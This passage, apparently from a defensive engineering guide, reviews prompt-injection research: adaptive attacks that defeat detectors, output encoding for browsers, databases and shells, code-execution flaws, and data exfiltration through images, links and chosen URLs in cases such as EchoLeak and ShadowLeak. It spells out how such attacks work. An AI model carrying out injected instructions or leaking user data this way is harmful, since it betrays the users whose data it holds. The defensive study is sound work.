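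He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Their six attack programs could observe the agent's transcript and whether the attack succeeded, but not filter scores. Four had a stated budget of between 80 and 260 tries per case. For each defence, the researchers took the highest attack success rate under fixed attacks and the highest under adaptive ones. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these highest rates was 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher under adaptive attacks.

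This comparison is uneven because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40. The adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on all 420, so He and colleagues chose 40 cases because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The highest rate for undefended Qwen3-4B also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so about half of the 20-point increase might have occurred without a defence.

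It is fairer to compare each filter with no defence on the same cases. The rates below are averages over all attacks of each kind, again for Qwen3-4B:

| | Fixed attacks: attack success | Fixed attacks: user's task completed | Adaptive attacks: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.3% | 44.5% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% |

PIGuard stopped about 90% of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it made no measurable difference to the adaptive ones. Out of 240 adaptive attacks, 77 succeeded with no defence, 81 with PIGuard and 67 with Prompt Guard. The difference between PIGuard and no defence is small enough to be chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, 34 attacks succeeded with no defence, 45 with PIGuard and 33 with Prompt Guard.

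Prompt Guard's average for fixed attacks also obscures large differences between templates. The filter stopped every attack that used either of two templates, but 31.2% of attacks that used a third succeeded. An attacker could find the more effective template without a sophisticated search.

### Attacks that nobody tuned to the filter

An attacker may only need to adapt to the agent, not the filter. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks browser agents in sandboxed copies of web applications. The system runs the agent on a harmless task to find which parts of a page the agent processes, then plants an injection in one of them. If the attack fails, a judge model decides whether the wording or the location was at fault, and the system revises it.

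The agents had no dedicated defences against injection. In ten runs on each of three applications, MUZZLE's injections achieved the attacker's goal 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for a fixed template from an earlier benchmark. The comparison favours MUZZLE because Syros and colleagues chose goals that it had already found a working attack for.

They then tested nine detectors on material from these attacks. The detectors received 109 clean page observations, 817 attacked ones made by inserting successful injections from a set of 79 into 31 page observations, and the 79 injections on their own.

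| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Injections caught without the page | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 89.5% | 55.7% | 98.2% |
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| First Prompt Guard | 22.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.8% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.3% | 31.6% | 0% |
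| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 0% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 89.5% of the attacked pages but 98% of the clean ones (107 of 109), so an alarm from it was no evidence of an attack. Syros and colleagues split long pages into 512-token chunks and used the highest chunk score for each page, which probably added to the false alarms.

Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 did much better on the injections alone than on whole pages, probably because the rest of the page diluted the hostile text. These Meta models classify harmful content in general, and detecting injections is not their main purpose. Their false positive rate of 0% is uncertain because the test included only 109 clean pages. A detector with a true false positive rate of almost 3% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

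MUZZLE revised its injections to influence the agent's model, without feedback from any detector. Detection rates were low even though the injections weren't designed to evade these detectors, and an attacker who also adapted to a detector could presumably lower the rates further. However, the sample is small and repetitive because the same pages and injections appear in many combinations.

### Why filters miss revised attacks

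He et al. attribute the failures to the fact that filters examine text the attacker controls. The attacker can keep the same goal and change whatever features the filter has learned to recognise, but can't change the user's request. They therefore argue that a defence should check whether the agent's next action follows from that request, which is close to what AlignmentCheck does with a separate judge.

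They also blame narrow training data. Training the model on a program's successful attacks may not fix this, because a program rewarded only for success tends to find one method that works and repeat it with small variations. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added such attacks to Qwen3-4B's training data and found that they were concentrated in two templates.

The extra training helped unevenly. For types of fixed attack left out of training, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one type rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5%. The model also completed fewer harmless tasks, 49.5% instead of 61.9%.

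To get more varied attacks, He and colleagues reward the attacking program for using strategies it hasn't used before. Counting different wordings wouldn't work, because a paraphrase can use the same strategy. Instead, a language model writes a short description of each attack's strategy, and another model converts the description into a list of numbers. If the columns of X are these lists, the method finds V and A that minimise

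½ ‖X − VA‖² + α ‖A‖₁.

The 32 columns of V represent basic strategies, and A contains the weights for combining them to reproduce each description. The second term, scaled by α, pushes most of these weights to zero, so that a few basic strategies account for each attack. A judge model then scores how well the known strategies explain a new attack, from 1 to 5. The diversity reward is 1 − (E − 1)/4, where E is this score, so it is 0 for a fully explained attack and 1 for a completely unfamiliar one. Every 50 training steps, the method adds successful new strategies to its records and recalculates V.

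He and colleagues tested the reward by training a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and measuring it against a type of attack absent from the training data. Without the reward, attack success rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the fifth. With it, attack success fell from 50% to 20%, which only matched the first-phase rate without the reward. Although the attacks did become more varied, this experiment is weak evidence that variety makes the defender more robust.

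### Training the agent to check its own actions

The full defence is called RETA. After each tool output, the agent's model writes out its reasoning before it acts. It must identify any content meant to redirect it, then check that its planned tool calls follow from the user's request alone. Training rewards the model for refusing the attacker's task and completing the user's task, and gives a smaller reward for reasoning that performs both checks.

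He and colleagues trained RETA on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested it on AgentDojo's four original environments. The table shows averages over the six adaptive attacks, except for the last column.

| Model and defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no defence | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
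| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaSecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

No single attack method succeeded against RETA in more than 7.5% of cases, but RETA's reasoning slows the agent. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which include email, the average run with Qwen3-4B took 11.3 seconds instead of 4.4 and used almost twice as many tokens.

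The low attack success rates may partly reflect weak attackers. He et al. copied the settings of one search method from Nasr et al., but used an attacking model with only four billion parameters. This search reached 25.0% against MetaSecAlign and 30.0% against MELON on Qwen3-4B, while Nasr et al. reached 96% and 76% on other models. RETA might also do much worse against a stronger attacker, and He et al. did not test it against human attackers.

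In some of RETA's remaining errors, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use information from a tool output that the user's task required. Such a refusal would be a particular problem for an employee who tells the assistant to give the restaurant whatever it needs, because the assistant can't work out what to send from that request alone.

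### Fewer attempts and less feedback

Unlike the attackers in these tests, a stranger who emails a malicious invoice usually can't see the filter's score or the agent's transcript, and may not even know that an assistant processed the message. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, strings optimised against one defence usually worked best against that defence, so an attacker who must guess the filter is at a disadvantage. A commercial filter that nobody outside the company can download or query is therefore probably safer in practice than the white-box results suggest.

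Attackers can test their injections before contacting the victim. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard and score as many drafts as they like. In MUZZLE's threat model, the attacker similarly develops the injection against a local copy of the agent, then posts it from an ordinary user account. This testing may not take long. In the main tests of MUZZLE with GPT-4o, the attack achieved its goal in 18 of 55 runs, and 14 of those 18 needed at most one round of revision after the first full attempt, although the system had already refined the wording against the model before that attempt.

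A filter can still be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited part of a wider defence because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Detectors also force a determined attacker to spend time preparing, although none of these studies measured how much.

Failed attempts can also warn the defender. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of success and a 90% chance of being caught, and the defender shuts the attacker out after k alarms. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

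1 − (0.90 / 0.91)ᵏ.

The attacker's chance of success is about 1.1% if the defender acts on the first alarm and 10.5% if the defender acts on the tenth, compared with 63% if the attacker can make 100 attempts undisturbed.

The calculation assumes that the defender can recognise the alarms as attacks and link them. Both are difficult, because most alarms are false and an attacker can change the address and wording of every message. Monitoring should work better against bulk campaigns, in which many employees receive similar text and one confirmed alarm can lead the defender to the other copies. It gives little protection against an attacker who has tested messages on a copy of the filter and sends the employee only one that passes.

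## Encoding model output for browsers, databases and shells

An injection that gets past the input filter can only do damage through the model's output. If that damage depends on a browser running a script or a shell running a command, ordinary code can prevent it without recognising the attack. An HTML encoder turns every angle bracket into plain text, whatever caused the model to write it, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker.

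OWASP's basic rule for output handling is to treat the model like any other user. Web developers already assume that anything a visitor types may be hostile, and they should assume the same of model output, because people who can influence the prompt can influence the output. To apply this rule, OWASP recommends that developers validate model output before it reaches backend functions, encode it for its destination and use parameterised queries for databases. It also recommends restricting which scripts a page can run and logging outputs to spot unusual patterns. OWASP refers developers to its general standard for web applications, the ASVS, for details of validation and encoding.

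Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight kinds of attack that pass through a model to an older type of web flaw. They conclude that the flaw usually lies in code that trusts the model's output, not in the model itself. One documented case is a cross-site scripting attack (one that runs a script inside someone else's web page) on the DeepSeek chatbot. The prompt contained a disguised script and an instruction to decode it. The chat page displayed the decoded reply as live HTML, so the browser ran the script, which could read the user's login token. A filter that searched the prompt for HTML would have found none, but encoding the reply would have stopped the script.

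### What each treatment guarantees

Encoding guarantees that the receiving system recovers the original characters as data, provided the encoder matches the context where the text is inserted. Sanitisation guarantees less, because it changes the text. It ensures that only permitted elements remain, and only if the sanitiser parses the text as the browser does.

Validation guarantees only that the output meets the stated rule. For example, a program can check that the model has supplied a real date, but the date may still be the wrong one. Parameter binding guarantees that a value can't change the structure of the command around it. None of the four shows whether the output is true or whether the employee wanted it.

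### One harmless string in seven places

Suppose the restaurant sends the employee a menu, and the assistant proposes this title for a calendar entry:

`Rosa's menu <draft>; 12 guests`

Nobody is attacking, but the apostrophe, angle brackets and semicolon all have special meanings somewhere. The correct treatment depends on where the title goes.

| Destination | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
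| HTML text | Encode `&`, `<` and `>` | `Rosa's menu &lt;draft&gt;; 12 guests` |
| HTML attribute | Encode quotation marks too, and put the value in quotation marks | `'Rosa&#39;s menu &lt;draft&gt;; 12 guests'` |
| JavaScript string | Use JavaScript's own escapes | `'Rosa\u0027s menu \u003Cdraft\u003E; 12 guests'` |
| Value in a URL | Percent-encode | `Rosa%27s%20menu%20%3Cdraft%3E%3B%2012%20guests` |
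| SQL value | Bind as a parameter | Original string, sent separately from the query |
| Shell argument | Pass in a list, without a shell | Original string, as one item in the list |
| Terminal | Remove control characters | Original string, which contains none |

If the program inserts the title into HTML text unchanged, the browser treats `<draft>` as an unknown tag and the word disappears. The browser could also run the contents of a script tag in the same position.

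**HTML attribute.** If a developer puts model output in a single-quoted attribute value, an apostrophe in the output ends the value, and the browser treats the rest as further attributes. An attacker could use this to add an attribute that runs a script. Some encoders for HTML text don't encode apostrophes, so they don't prevent this. Encoding apostrophes for HTML isn't enough in attributes that contain JavaScript, such as `onclick`, because the browser decodes them before it runs the script. Developers should keep model output out of these attributes.

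**JavaScript string.** A string inside a script element needs JavaScript escapes instead of HTML encoding, because the browser doesn't decode HTML character codes there. An HTML-encoded title would contain the literal text `Rosa&#39;s`. HTML encoding also leaves backslashes alone, and a backslash at the end of a value stops the closing quotation mark from ending the string. Angle brackets need escaping too. The browser looks for the closing script tag before it interprets any JavaScript, so that tag ends the script even inside a string.

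**URL.** In a web address, `&` separates parameters and `#` starts a part that the browser doesn't send to the server, so if a program adds the HTML-encoded title to an address, the server receives only `Rosa`. Percent-encoding the title prevents this. If the address then goes into a link on a page, the program should also HTML-encode the complete address, because the browser will decode the attribute before it follows the link. If the model supplies the whole address, the program must also check that it begins with a permitted scheme, such as `https`, because some schemes run scripts.

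**SQL value.** If the value is pasted into the query, the apostrophe ends it early. Escaping can prevent this, usually by doubling the apostrophe, but the rules differ between databases. MySQL normally also treats a backslash as an escape character, while standard SQL does not. Escaping quotation marks doesn't protect a number such as the guest count, which has no quotation marks around it, so hostile text can continue the query. A bound parameter avoids these problems. OWASP's recommendation to use parameterised queries for all database operations involving model output is therefore better advice than its example of SQL escaping.

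HTML encoding would replace this apostrophe, but the database would then store `Rosa&#39;s`, and a search for "Rosa's" would miss the entry. Binding works only for values, not for table names or sort orders, which are part of the query's structure. If the model chooses one of these, the program should look it up in a fixed list.

**Shell argument.** A shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands and angle brackets as instructions to read or write files. The apostrophe in the title opens a quotation that never closes, so the shell would report an error. The HTML-encoded title would also fail. In common Unix shells, `&` runs the preceding command in the background and the `#` after it starts a comment, so the calendar program would again receive only `Rosa`.

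Developers can avoid the shell's rules by starting the calendar program directly and passing the title in a list of arguments, so that no shell parses it. The program may still treat a title that begins with a hyphen as an option, so developers should mark where the options end or reject such titles. The list also gives no protection if the program itself later passes the title to a shell.

**Terminal.** Coding assistants often display the model's output in a terminal. The restaurant's title is harmless there, but invisible control characters can be dangerous. The escape character, for example, starts sequences that can move the cursor, overwrite earlier text or, in some terminals, change the clipboard. An attacker could use them to hide a command from the person who has to approve it. HTML encoding leaves the escape character in place and clutters the screen with codes such as `&lt;`. The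 program should remove all control characters except line breaks and tabs, then add any colours itself.

Real applications also send model output to destinations other than browsers, databases and shells. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that used the model's reply as a template for Jinja2, a program that fills in page templates. Jinja2 evaluates expressions in a template, so an attacker who controlled the reply could run commands on the server. The fix, which resembles parameter binding, is for the developer to write the template in advance and supply the reply as a value to insert.

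### Why encoding comes last

The same title may go to a database, a web page and a terminal, so the program should keep the original string and encode a copy for each destination. If it HTML-encodes the title on arrival, the encoding is wrong everywhere except on a web page. Even on a web page, the title may be encoded twice, because most modern page-building tools encode text automatically. The second encoding turns the `&` of `&lt;` into `&amp;`, and the employee sees `&lt;draft&gt;` on the screen instead of `<draft>`.

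Double encoding usually affects only how text looks, but the obvious fixes are dangerous. A developer might turn off the second encoder, which may be the only one protecting text that arrives by another route. Or they might decode the text once more before display, which lets the browser interpret any markup in it again.

Encoding model output too early can leave some messages unprotected. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents repair known flaws, including one in ChuanhuChatGPT, an open-source chat interface. HTML from the model reached a display component whose sanitisation was switched off. The agent added encoding to the step that prepares ordinary messages for display, which blocked three versions of the attack. Another version still worked because messages that already had their display formatting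 skipped this step. The project's developers had switched sanitisation back on in the display component, which every message passes through.

### Markdown and streamed replies

Chatbots usually write Markdown, and the application converts it to HTML so that the user sees headings, lists and bold text. Encoding the resulting HTML would display the tags as text, so the application has to sanitise it instead. A typical list of permitted elements includes paragraphs, lists, tables, emphasis and links with an approved scheme. The sanitiser removes everything else, including scripts and attributes that can run them.

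Sanitisation should come after Markdown is converted to HTML, because standard Markdown allows raw HTML and the conversion can also create links that weren't HTML before. Encoding the Markdown beforehand gives inconsistent results. In ordinary text, `&lt;draft&gt;` appears correctly as `<draft>`, but inside a code sample the converter encodes it a second time, and the reader sees `&lt;draft&gt;`. Many converters can treat raw HTML as plain text, which is a useful extra precaution. A sanitised reply can still contain a valid link or image that sends private data to an attacker, and stopping those requires checking where they point.

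When an application streams a reply, it displays the text while the model is still writing it, so a tag may arrive in two pieces, such as `<dra` and `ft>`. A sanitiser that checks each piece separately finds no tag in either, but joining the pieces creates one. At each update, the application should convert and sanitise all the Markdown received so far and replace the displayed text with the result.

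This means processing the beginning of the reply many times. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, updating after every token means processing

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens,

while updating every 20 tokens reduces the total to

20 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 25,500.

When a streamed reply is plain text, the browser can add each piece to the page as text, so no tag can form. In a terminal, a filter that looks for complete control sequences can miss one that arrives in two pieces. Removing every escape character avoids this problem, because a single character is never split between pieces once the program has decoded the text.

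### Content Security Policy as a second barrier

Developers occasionally miss a place where output needs encoding, and a Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the resulting damage in a browser. A CSP is a set of rules, normally sent by the server with the page, that defines which scripts the browser may run.

In one strict version, the server generates a new random value, called a nonce, for each response. It puts the nonce in the policy and on each of the page's own script tags, and the browser runs only scripts with a matching nonce. If a script from the model's output gets into the page, it won't run, because the attacker can't guess the nonce. The policy also blocks scripts in attributes and links. The browser can report blocked scripts to the developers, which may help them find a missing encoder.

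A content security policy loses most of its value if it permits all scripts written directly into the page, as some older sites require. Even a strict policy doesn't help when the server inserts unescaped model output into one of its own scripts, because that script has a valid nonce. The browser will still display injected HTML that contains no script, such as a fake login form. The policy also doesn't protect databases or shells.

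### When the output is meant to be code

When the user wants the model to write a query, a web page or a program, encoding the output would turn the code into text that does nothing. It is safest not to run the output at all. JFrog, a software-security company that analysed a code-execution flaw in the database assistant Vanna AI in 2024, points out that prompt injection is much less risky when the model isn't connected to a system that can act. If users mostly ask a few kinds of question, developers can write the queries themselves and let the model supply only the values, which the program can bind. Otherwise, they have to restrict what the generated code can do.

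**Generated SQL.** For an early study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job-search chatbot with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an SQL query, LangChain ran it, and the model wrote an answer from the results. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

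Pedro and colleagues found that with LangChain's default prompt, a visitor could delete a table, change a record or read everyone's details by asking the chatbot, and each attack worked in all 30 attempts. They then added rules to the prompt that forbade changes and restricted what the chatbot could read. Reworded attacks got past both rules in every attempt. In an indirect attack, text in a job advertisement made the chatbot change another user's email address when someone asked about vacancies.

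These models are obsolete, and current ones might refuse more of the requests. The defences remain relevant because most of them don't depend on the model's behaviour. Pedro and colleagues tested four on an online bookshop:

| Defence | What it stopped | What it left open | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database role | Deleting and changing data | Reading other users' data | Negligible |
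| Rewriting each query | Reading other users' data | Deleting and changing data | 1.87 ms |
| Putting the user's own data in the prompt in advance | Reading other users' data | Deleting and changing data | 0.7 ms |
| A second model that checks query results | Instructions hidden in records | Direct requests, and injections aimed at the second model | About 0.4 s |

Together, the four defences stopped all seven attacks in the study. This is a small, fixed set, and an adaptive attacker would probably concentrate on the second model. But an attacker can't use a prompt to override the permissions of a read-only database role.

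The query rewriter replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller version of it. For a user whose number is 5, `users` becomes

`(SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5)`

so a query for every email address returns only that user's own. The rewriter has to find every reference to the table, including unusual ones. Some databases, among them PostgreSQL, can apply such a condition themselves, which is safer because no query from that account can avoid it. Even with both restrictions, the model can write a query so slow that it overloads the database.

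A program can also parse the query and check it against an allowlist, accepting it only if it is a single read operation that uses permitted tables and functions. Searching for dangerous words is a poor substitute for parsing. A flaw in LlamaIndex, another toolkit for language-model applications, let a hostile query create files on the server with SQLite's ATTACH command. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a coding agent blocked the word with a pattern rule, which also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that lets a program refuse particular actions. SQLite applies it after parsing the query, so there is no second parser that might interpret the query differently.

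If the assistant builds an interactive chart in HTML, removing the scripts would break it, so the application can display the chart in a sandboxed frame, a page within the page that the browser isolates. If the frame allows scripts but denies access to the application's own site, the chart can respond to clicks but can't read the employee's login cookies or change the surrounding page. If the frame allows both and the chart comes from the application's own address, a script can remove the sandbox. The sandbox also doesn't stop the chart from imitating a login page or, without further rules, from sending its data to another server.

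**Generated programs.** *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a tool that finds remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's server. LLMSmith traces paths through the source code of model toolkits, from functions that accept a user's question to functions that execute code. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 toolkits, and the toolkits' developers confirmed 17 of them.

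The LLMSmith researchers attacked 51 public applications and succeeded with 17. They could run code on the server in 16 and gained full administrator rights in four of those. The overall success rate of 33% understates the risk because 13 of the applications crashed or malfunctioned and ten couldn't run code at all. The attacks succeeded against 61% of the remaining 28. Only two applications had protection that demonstrably stopped the attack.

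Both of those ran the generated code in the user's browser with Pyodide, a version of Python made for browsers. This protects the server, but Pyodide supports fewer libraries and can be slow to load. Running the code in the browser also moves the risk to the user, because code in the application's own page may be able to use their login. The application should therefore run Pyodide in a sandboxed frame.

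Home-made restrictions did worse. PandasAI, a data-analysis toolkit, limited the words and functions that generated Python could use, but the LLMSmith researchers got around the limits with features built into the language. AutoGPT, an early agent, ran each piece of code in a separate container, a lightweight form of isolation. This design is stronger, but earlier researchers had found that the code could escape by overwriting the container's configuration file.

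Isolated execution therefore needs a boundary that the generated code can't edit, such as a virtual machine or a well-configured container, with limits on time and memory. The isolated environment should contain no passwords or access keys. Many of the applications stored the key for their language model where any code on the server could read it, so an attacker could have stolen it with one command. Without network access, the code can't send data out directly, but it can still misuse the files it receives or return a false result, and a flaw in the isolation software could let it escape.

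### How often applications get this wrong

A later tool, *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), searches for the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. It treats everything a model returns as contaminated and follows it through the source code to 236 functions that can do harm. A language model then judges whether any check along the way is adequate. Of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27 and LLMSmith found 17, though LLMSmith couldn't analyse some of the projects.

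A scan of 4,772 open-source projects reported 101 dangerous paths in 75 of them. Running code or commands accounted for 74 paths, reading or writing files for 15 and requests to other servers for nine. Developers had confirmed only seven vulnerabilities by publication. In a breakdown of the scanning tool's components on the same projects, about a third of the cases it reported (36 of 114) were false alarms. The 101 paths include no browser cases, so the scan doesn't measure how often web pages display model output without encoding it.

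Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 public vulnerability records for open-source AI components, reviewed them by hand, and found only 41 in which the attack needs a language model. In 20 of the 41, the application ran code or expressions that the model had written. Generated queries and tool actions accounted for seven each, unsafe display of output for four, and parsing of output for three. Of the 41, 21 have a critical rating. These counts cover only vulnerabilities that people found and reported, mostly in popular toolkits, so they don't show how common each mistake is in finished products.

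Two examples are from 2025. In Langroid, an agent toolkit, an attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression into a query plan, which could run commands on the server when Langroid evaluated it. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the flaw was in the code that parses the model's tool calls, so flaws can occur even before the output reaches its intended destination.

Searching vulnerability records for "missing encoding" would overlook most of the 41. About two-thirds of them use one of four entries in the public catalogue of software weaknesses for injection or for running code or commands. These entries describe what the attacker can do and don't specify which treatment of the output was missing. The catalogue also has an entry for improper encoding, CWE-116, and a newer one for failing to validate the output of generative AI, CWE-1426. *Shifting from Injection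 to Interaction* (2026) uses CWE-116 for the example of a bank's chatbot whose replies run scripts in customers' browsers.

Known flaws can be difficult to repair. Across 20 combinations of coding agent and model, the agents repaired an average of 25.8% of the 41 flaws. In 15 combinations, they repaired none of the flaws in displaying output, although there were at most four to attempt. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left part of the attack open. Other patches stopped the attack but broke a legitimate function, as the rule against the word "attach" did.

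None of these studies ran the same application with and without correct encoding and counted the successful attacks. The bookshop test comes closest, but its defences were permissions, rewritten queries, preloaded data and a second model, not encoding. Ma and colleagues replayed malicious outputs against repaired software, but they kept only attacks that the developers' own patch blocked, so their test can't measure how often such patches fail. The missing comparison matters less for an encoder than for a classifier, because an engineer can check an encoder against the written rules of HTML or JavaScript. It matters more for learning how often developers overlook a destination, which only tests on real applications could show.

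## Stopping data leaks through links, images and replies

Correct encoding doesn't stop a leak, because an address that carries private data can be perfectly well formed. Suppose hidden instructions in an email make the assistant end its summary with a small image from an address like this:

`https://example.com/logo.png?note=12%20guests`

The part after the question mark is data for the server, and its percent-encoding is correct. A sanitiser that permits images with an `https` address leaves it unchanged. When the browser displays the summary, it requests the image, and whoever runs the server can find the note in the log. If the attacker runs the server and the note contains the whole guest list, the list leaks without the employee clicking anything. Better encoding would not prevent this, because it only helps the data reach the server intact.

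### Ways out of the application

Images suit attackers because browsers load them automatically. Microsoft also lists links, which the user must click, and tools that can write to a public place, such as a code repository. Its last example is a covert channel, in which an outsider can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool and so learn one bit of information, such as whether an employee has accepted an offer.

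Like browsers, messaging apps load web addresses. They fetch the page behind a link to show a preview, and the security company PromptArmor points out that a link in an assistant's message can therefore leak data before anyone clicks it. An application that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages, a remedy that Willison (2024) attributes to the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

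Images in email can also leak data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork from May 2026. The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened those messages, the images in them contacted outside servers. The leaked data could include download links that gave the attacker the user's files.

Sometimes the AI provider's servers send the request that leaks the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. OpenAI's servers made that visit, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it.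 A browser rule could not have stopped the leak, so the developer has to control requests at every point where they can leave the system.

### Loading nothing automatically

The simplest control is to load nothing until the user chooses to. The application can show a placeholder for each image and print links as plain text. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a leak in Amazon Q for Business by no longer rendering links. This works but is inconvenient, since people often want to open an answer's sources.

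If links stay clickable, a single click can leak data. *Trust No AI* also describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which a link carried data from the user's inbox in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it that July. Showing the full address before opening a link therefore helps only if the application also reveals or rejects invisible characters.

Warnings are weaker still, because people get used to clicking through them. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid developers used a coding tool, and partway through each session a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission requests. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. A warning about a link may work better, particularly if it appears rarely, but it's unlikely to stop most leaks by itself.

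### Allowing only certain domains

A domain allowlist permits requests only to sites the developer has chosen. In a browser, a Content Security Policy, which can also block scripts, can enforce such a list for images. Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to stop its Bing chatbot from loading images in general, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger had reported the same leak to OpenAI, which added its first protection that December.

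An allowlist assumes that data sent to an allowed domain can't reach the attacker. This assumption can fail in several ways:

- **The site redirects.** OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses. A browser that enforces a Content Security Policy checks the new domain too, but an agent's own fetching code may check only the first one.
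- **The site fetches on request.** Some services accept an address and retrieve it from their own servers. The browser has no way to check this second request.
- **Outsiders have accounts there.** Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, and researchers showed that an agent could upload a user's files there to an attacker's account. Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a public service on which anyone can log incoming requests.
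- **The domain changes hands.** Salesforce's agent product still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

Willison reports the last two kinds of failure. Salesforce responded by correcting its list and adding a check that stops the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

An allowlist is safest when it names individual hosts that serve only fixed files. An entry that covers every host under a large company's domain is risky, because few developers know what all those hosts do. Even a good list restricts what users can do. OpenAI adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

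### Removing links from the output

An output filter can instead delete outside links and images from the reply. It has to find them all first, which is difficult because Markdown and HTML both allow several ways of writing the same link. If the filter searches only for the most common form, the display component may still turn another form into a working link.

Like a sanitiser, the filter should therefore work on the converted HTML, where ordinary code can check every element that could trigger a request. It must also run in every version of the product. Rehberger found that OpenAI's early protection was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

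### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's newer approach is to check whether an exact address was public before the conversation. OpenAI runs a crawler that records addresses on the open web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the application looks it up in the crawler's index. ChatGPT can load the address if it is there. Otherwise, the application has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

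An address the model just built from an employee's guest list won't be in the index, even if it points to a well-known site. The check doesn't need to identify private data or judge a site's reputation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

But the agent still chooses which public address to visit, and the choice can carry information. If an attacker's site has *N* pages in the index, a single visit can reveal up to log₂ *N* bits. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, that is about 5.2 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so four visits would be enough:

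36⁴ = 1,679,616.

Sending a 2,000-character letter one character at a time would take 2,000 visits. The control therefore makes documents much harder to steal but protects short secrets far less. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this channel.

Rehberger suggests storing responses for a few minutes or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure would disrupt a fixed code in which each page stands for one letter, but visiting four different pages from a set of 36 in a known order can still express 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 values. Limiting how many times the agent can visit a site after reading private data would do more to reduce how much can leak.

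Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude had a similar weakness. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to open links found on fetched pages. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer to a hostile site, one letter at a time, by choosing which links on its page to open. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed that permission.

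### EchoLeak: four safeguards in a row

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and chat history. It is a useful case because Microsoft already had most of these controls in place.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which researchers at Aim Security developed. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put the most sensitive information it has retrieved into the address of an image. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends the data outside the company.

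| Safeguard | What it relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
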